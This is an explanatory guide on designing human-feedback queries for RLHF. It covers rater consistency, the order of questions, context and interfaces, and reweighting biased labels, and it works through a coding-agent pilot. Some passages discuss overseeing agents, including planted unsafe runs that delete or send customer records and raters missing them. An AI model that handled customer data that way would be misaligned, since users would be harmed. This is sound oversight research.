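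For politeness, the developer also shows raters the rest of the conversation. Three verdicts change, two for the better and one for the worse. That is no more than chance would produce, so the extra reading isn't worth raters' time.

For the question about steps, the developer adds the task description and any earlier output that the marked step relied on. For example, deleting the old records at step 150 is sensible only if the backup at step 40 worked. Adding this context changes 36 verdicts. Of these, 29 now match the reference set, four no longer do, and three go from "can't tell" to a wrong answer. Matches rise from 58 to 83, close to the experts' own agreement of 86. In the comparison group, only 14 verdicts change, about as many for the better as for the worse. The developer should keep this context and probably has little to gain from adding more.

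To improve the safety judgments, the developer first adds the 40 steps before each clip. This doesn't help, as raters still recognise only two of the ten unsafe runs. The developer then replaces the clip with a list of every step in the run that copied, deleted or sent customer records, along with a program's count of the records before and after. Raters now recognise nine unsafe runs and correctly pass 88 of the 90 safe ones.

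Catching nine out of ten planted faults is still weak evidence, because it is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 55% to almost 100%. Catching 45 out of 50 would narrow the range to 78% to 97%. The developer can get to 50 by planting more faults, as long as they resemble real ones. The final version of the query design also needs a test on new runs, because a developer who tried several designs on the same 100 runs may have picked one that happens to suit them.

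### Swapping the order

The developer has put the questions about steps and safety on one screen. Raters call 29 of the 100 steps not sensible when the question about steps comes first, and 41 when the safety question comes first, perhaps because they are then already looking for danger. Giving the two questions to different people would fix this.

If the query is a comparison, the developer should also show each pair with the sides swapped. Suppose the developer wants to train the agent to write more politely and tests 100 pairs of messages. In 88 pairs, most raters prefer the same message both times. In the other 12, most choose the same side both times, and that side is the left in nine of them. The developer should randomize the sides and also check whether the messages in those 12 pairs are too similar to compare or too long for raters to read properly.

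### Repeating and rewording

After several days, when raters have had time to forget their answers, they judge some of the same items again. They give the same answer for 95% of messages, 82% of steps and 97% of runs. If a rater has a settled view on a yes-or-no question but slips at random with probability $e$, the chance of giving the same answer twice is

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2$$

An $e$ of 0.10 gives 0.82, so raters seem to make a mistake on about one step in ten. A majority of three would then be wrong only 3% of the time. For judgments on a graded scale, the developer can use the Spearman-Brown formula to find how many raters to average. But adding raters won't help if people have no settled view on the question.

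Asking the same person to rate an item more than once can identify questions that people don't answer consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at 44 cases in which someone had rated an identical chatbot exchange more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to content that gave people no real basis for a preference, and 14 to content that people could reasonably see in different ways, such as a neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model. The developer should drop items that give no real basis for a preference. Where content can reasonably be seen in different ways, the question should state what matters, for example whether a neutral answer counts as balanced or evasive.

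Rewording an item tests whether people respond to its meaning. In data on harmful requests, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points between two requests that the researchers considered equivalent. One person scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 for harmfulness and a similar request in different words at 0. For the coding agent, the developer could ask half the raters whether a step was "sensible" and half whether it was "a reasonable thing to do next". If the results differ, raters need a definition and a few examples.

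Keeping the query and removing inconsistent raters can change the results. In the same data, the more consistent half of raters scored requests about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half did. Ghafouri and colleagues also couldn't predict inconsistency well from people's background or personality, so screening applicants wouldn't help much. They leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

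Repeating or rewording a question won't reveal that raters consistently understand it differently from the developer. To find this out, the developer can ask a few people to explain their answers aloud. If someone says that a run was safe because "the program didn't crash", the question should mention customers' data. With more raters, the developer can also check whether people from different groups who agree on most items answer one question differently.

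### Reading the "can't tell" answers

Raters need to know exactly when to answer "not sure". *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026) asks people whether a self-driving system's planned path adds any threat compared with an expert driver's. Its guide reserves "not sure" for cases that raters can't judge from the evidence shown. The paper also reports that interface design was crucial for stable labels.

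The developer should also ask raters what they were missing. With the added context, nine "can't tell" verdicts remain on the coding agent's steps. In six cases, raters didn't understand a database command, so the developer should recruit people who do. In the other three, the record doesn't contain the necessary information, and "can't tell" is the right answer.

The same answer can also be a personal habit. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports 4,200 judgments of chatbot replies from 32 trained raters, who could prefer either reply or choose "neutral". People who often chose "neutral" when judging helpfulness also tended to do so when judging harmlessness, with a correlation of 0.73. Only ten people did both tasks, so the true correlation could be from about 0.2 to 0.9, and "neutral" can mean "equally good" as well as "can't tell". Still, the developer should count "can't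 tell" answers by rater as well as by clip. If most come from one person, that person may need clearer instructions. If several people give them for the same clip, the clip probably lacks something they need to judge it.

A low count of "can't tell" verdicts doesn't prove that the clips contain enough information to judge. The original safety question produced only four because nothing in the clips suggested that anything was missing.

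By the end of the pilot, the developer has three different queries.

| Question | What raters see | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Polite message | The message and the request it answers | One rater |
| Sensible step | The step, the task and the earlier output it relied on, but nothing later | Three raters who know databases |
| Safe run | Every step that copied, deleted or sent records, with counts before and after | Two raters, with an engineer for disagreements and "can't tell" |

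The later labels should include the rater's identity, the time, and the order of the items and sides, and some items should appear twice. Ghafouri and colleagues chose their datasets partly because more widely used ones lack the repeats and timing needed for these checks. They suggest that even a small set of repeated items is useful, though nobody knows how small the set can be.

### Interfaces that help raters notice more

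A pilot can also compare interfaces. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) tested an interface for comparing videos of a robot arm moving cans between tables. Half of the 42 participants saw each pair of videos side by side. The other half also had buttons that jumped to key moments, such as a collision or the robot letting go of a can, and charts of any feature on which a video was unusual. Everyone compared 105 different pairs and then saw ten of them again in the same session.

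| Measure | Videos only | With added information |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer on repeated pairs | 79% | 89% |
| Total time | 1,350 s | 1,877 s |
| Mental effort (1 to 7) | 3.28 | 3.00 |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 4.81 | 5.29 |
| Boredom (1 to 7) | 4.95 | 4.19 |

People who saw only the videos were less consistent but about as confident, and the differences in confidence and mental effort were not statistically significant. Of these 21 people, 18 later admitted they had not considered how much power the robot used, and 14 admitted they had ignored the force of contact. Neither is visible in a video.

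Judging with the added information took 39% longer, and the other group could have used that time to judge many more pairs. The system also chose the order of the pairs and gave people feedback on their consistency, so the study can't show which change helped. Highlighting a feature could also make people more consistent just by leading them all to rely on it. Lyu and colleagues had too few labels to test whether training on them would produce a better reward model.

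*DxHF* (2025) measured something closer to accuracy. Its interface splits two chatbot replies into separate claims, fades the less relevant ones and draws lines between claims on the same topic. In a test with 160 people, 66.3% of choices made with this interface matched the existing label, compared with 61.6% when the same people used an ordinary layout. Each choice took 18 seconds longer on average. The gain rose to 6.4 percentage points when the researchers left out choices people were completely certain about. The existing labels were other people's preferences, so they could be wrong too. The interface also relies on a language model to select which claims to emphasise, and one participant warned that people might judge the pieces without reading either reply as a whole.

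Raters can also judge several clips at once. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten specialists sorted clips of a simulated robot into a better group and a worse one, and the system turned each decision into several comparisons. They produced 86.7% more comparisons than they did with ordinary pairs in the same time, and 10.8% were wrong, compared with 12.8% for pairs. Robots trained on the group comparisons scored higher on average, but ten people were too few to establish a difference. The specialists found the method more demanding, and one careless decision about a group can create several wrong labels.

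Better displays help people find out what a software agent did. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about agents' runs, such as which files the agent had produced. They answered faster and more accurately with a new display than with a standard one, getting 93% right instead of 80%. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) report that people understood runs and diagnosed errors better with a visual map of the agent's actions than with ordinary logs. The 12 experienced users they interviewed beforehand had doubted agents' own summaries and wanted evidence of what the agent had done.

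But finding a step is easier than judging it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, people who missed an error were more confident in their wrong answer with the redesigned display than with the old one. A pilot should therefore compare displays by how many faults raters catch in the reference set, not just by speed or by how much raters like them.

### Giving less weight to doubtful labels

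Developers can also try to correct labels they have already collected. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, add a number $\beta$ to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (R_1 - R_2)}}$$

With $\beta$ = 1, this is the standard formula. With $\beta$ close to 0, the model treats the rater's choice as almost a coin toss and learns little from it. Usually $\beta$ is the same for every comparison, but Horter and colleagues calculate it separately for each:

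$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

Here $D$ is a language model's estimate of the probability that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, $\theta$ is the value of $D$ at which $\beta$ falls to one half, and $k$ sets how sharply $\beta$ falls as $D$ rises. For example, with $k$ = 10 and $\theta$ = 0.5, $\beta$ is 0.95 when $D$ is 0.2 and 0.05 when $D$ is 0.8.

Suppose three raters choose a biased answer, one chooses the correct answer, and the language model assigns their choices these values of $\beta$. If the two answers start with equal rewards, each choice shifts the reward model in proportion to its $\beta$. The three biased choices have a combined weight of 0.15 and the correct one has a weight of 0.95, so the reward model moves toward the correct answer. The estimate of $\beta$ depends on the answer chosen as well as the question, so a rater who avoids a well-known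 trap keeps full influence.

Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to provoke cognitive biases, such as judging a detailed description more probable than a general one that includes it. They paired each correct answer with a typical biased one, trained a reward model on the pairs, and used that model to train a language model. The table shows how often the language model gave correct answers after this training.

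| Biased labels for each correct one | $\beta$ fixed at 1 | $\beta$ set for each comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Without any of this training, the language model was right 42.4% of the time. The results depended heavily on whether the judging model could recognise each bias. It was more than 85% accurate for 21 types of bias, and for these the method improved results by over 80 percentage points. For four types, its accuracy was close to chance, and the improvement was at most one point.

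The main limit is that the researchers constructed the biased labels themselves instead of collecting them from raters. Every pair had a known correct answer and another that showed a particular bias. Real raters' errors are often milder and harder to recognise. A judging model that can reliably spot the biased answer could also label many of the pairs itself, so a developer would need to find out what the human labels add. Horter and colleagues also acknowledge a risk of paternalism, since the method lets a language model overrule what people said they preferred.

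The method also can't supply facts that raters never saw. In the coding example, a language model given the same ten steps has no more evidence than the raters had against the eight unsafe runs they passed. Even if it flagged those runs, giving their labels less weight wouldn't train the reward model to treat them as unsafe. A developer can first test the method on the pilot data by checking whether the labels that lose weight are the ones that disagree with the reference set.
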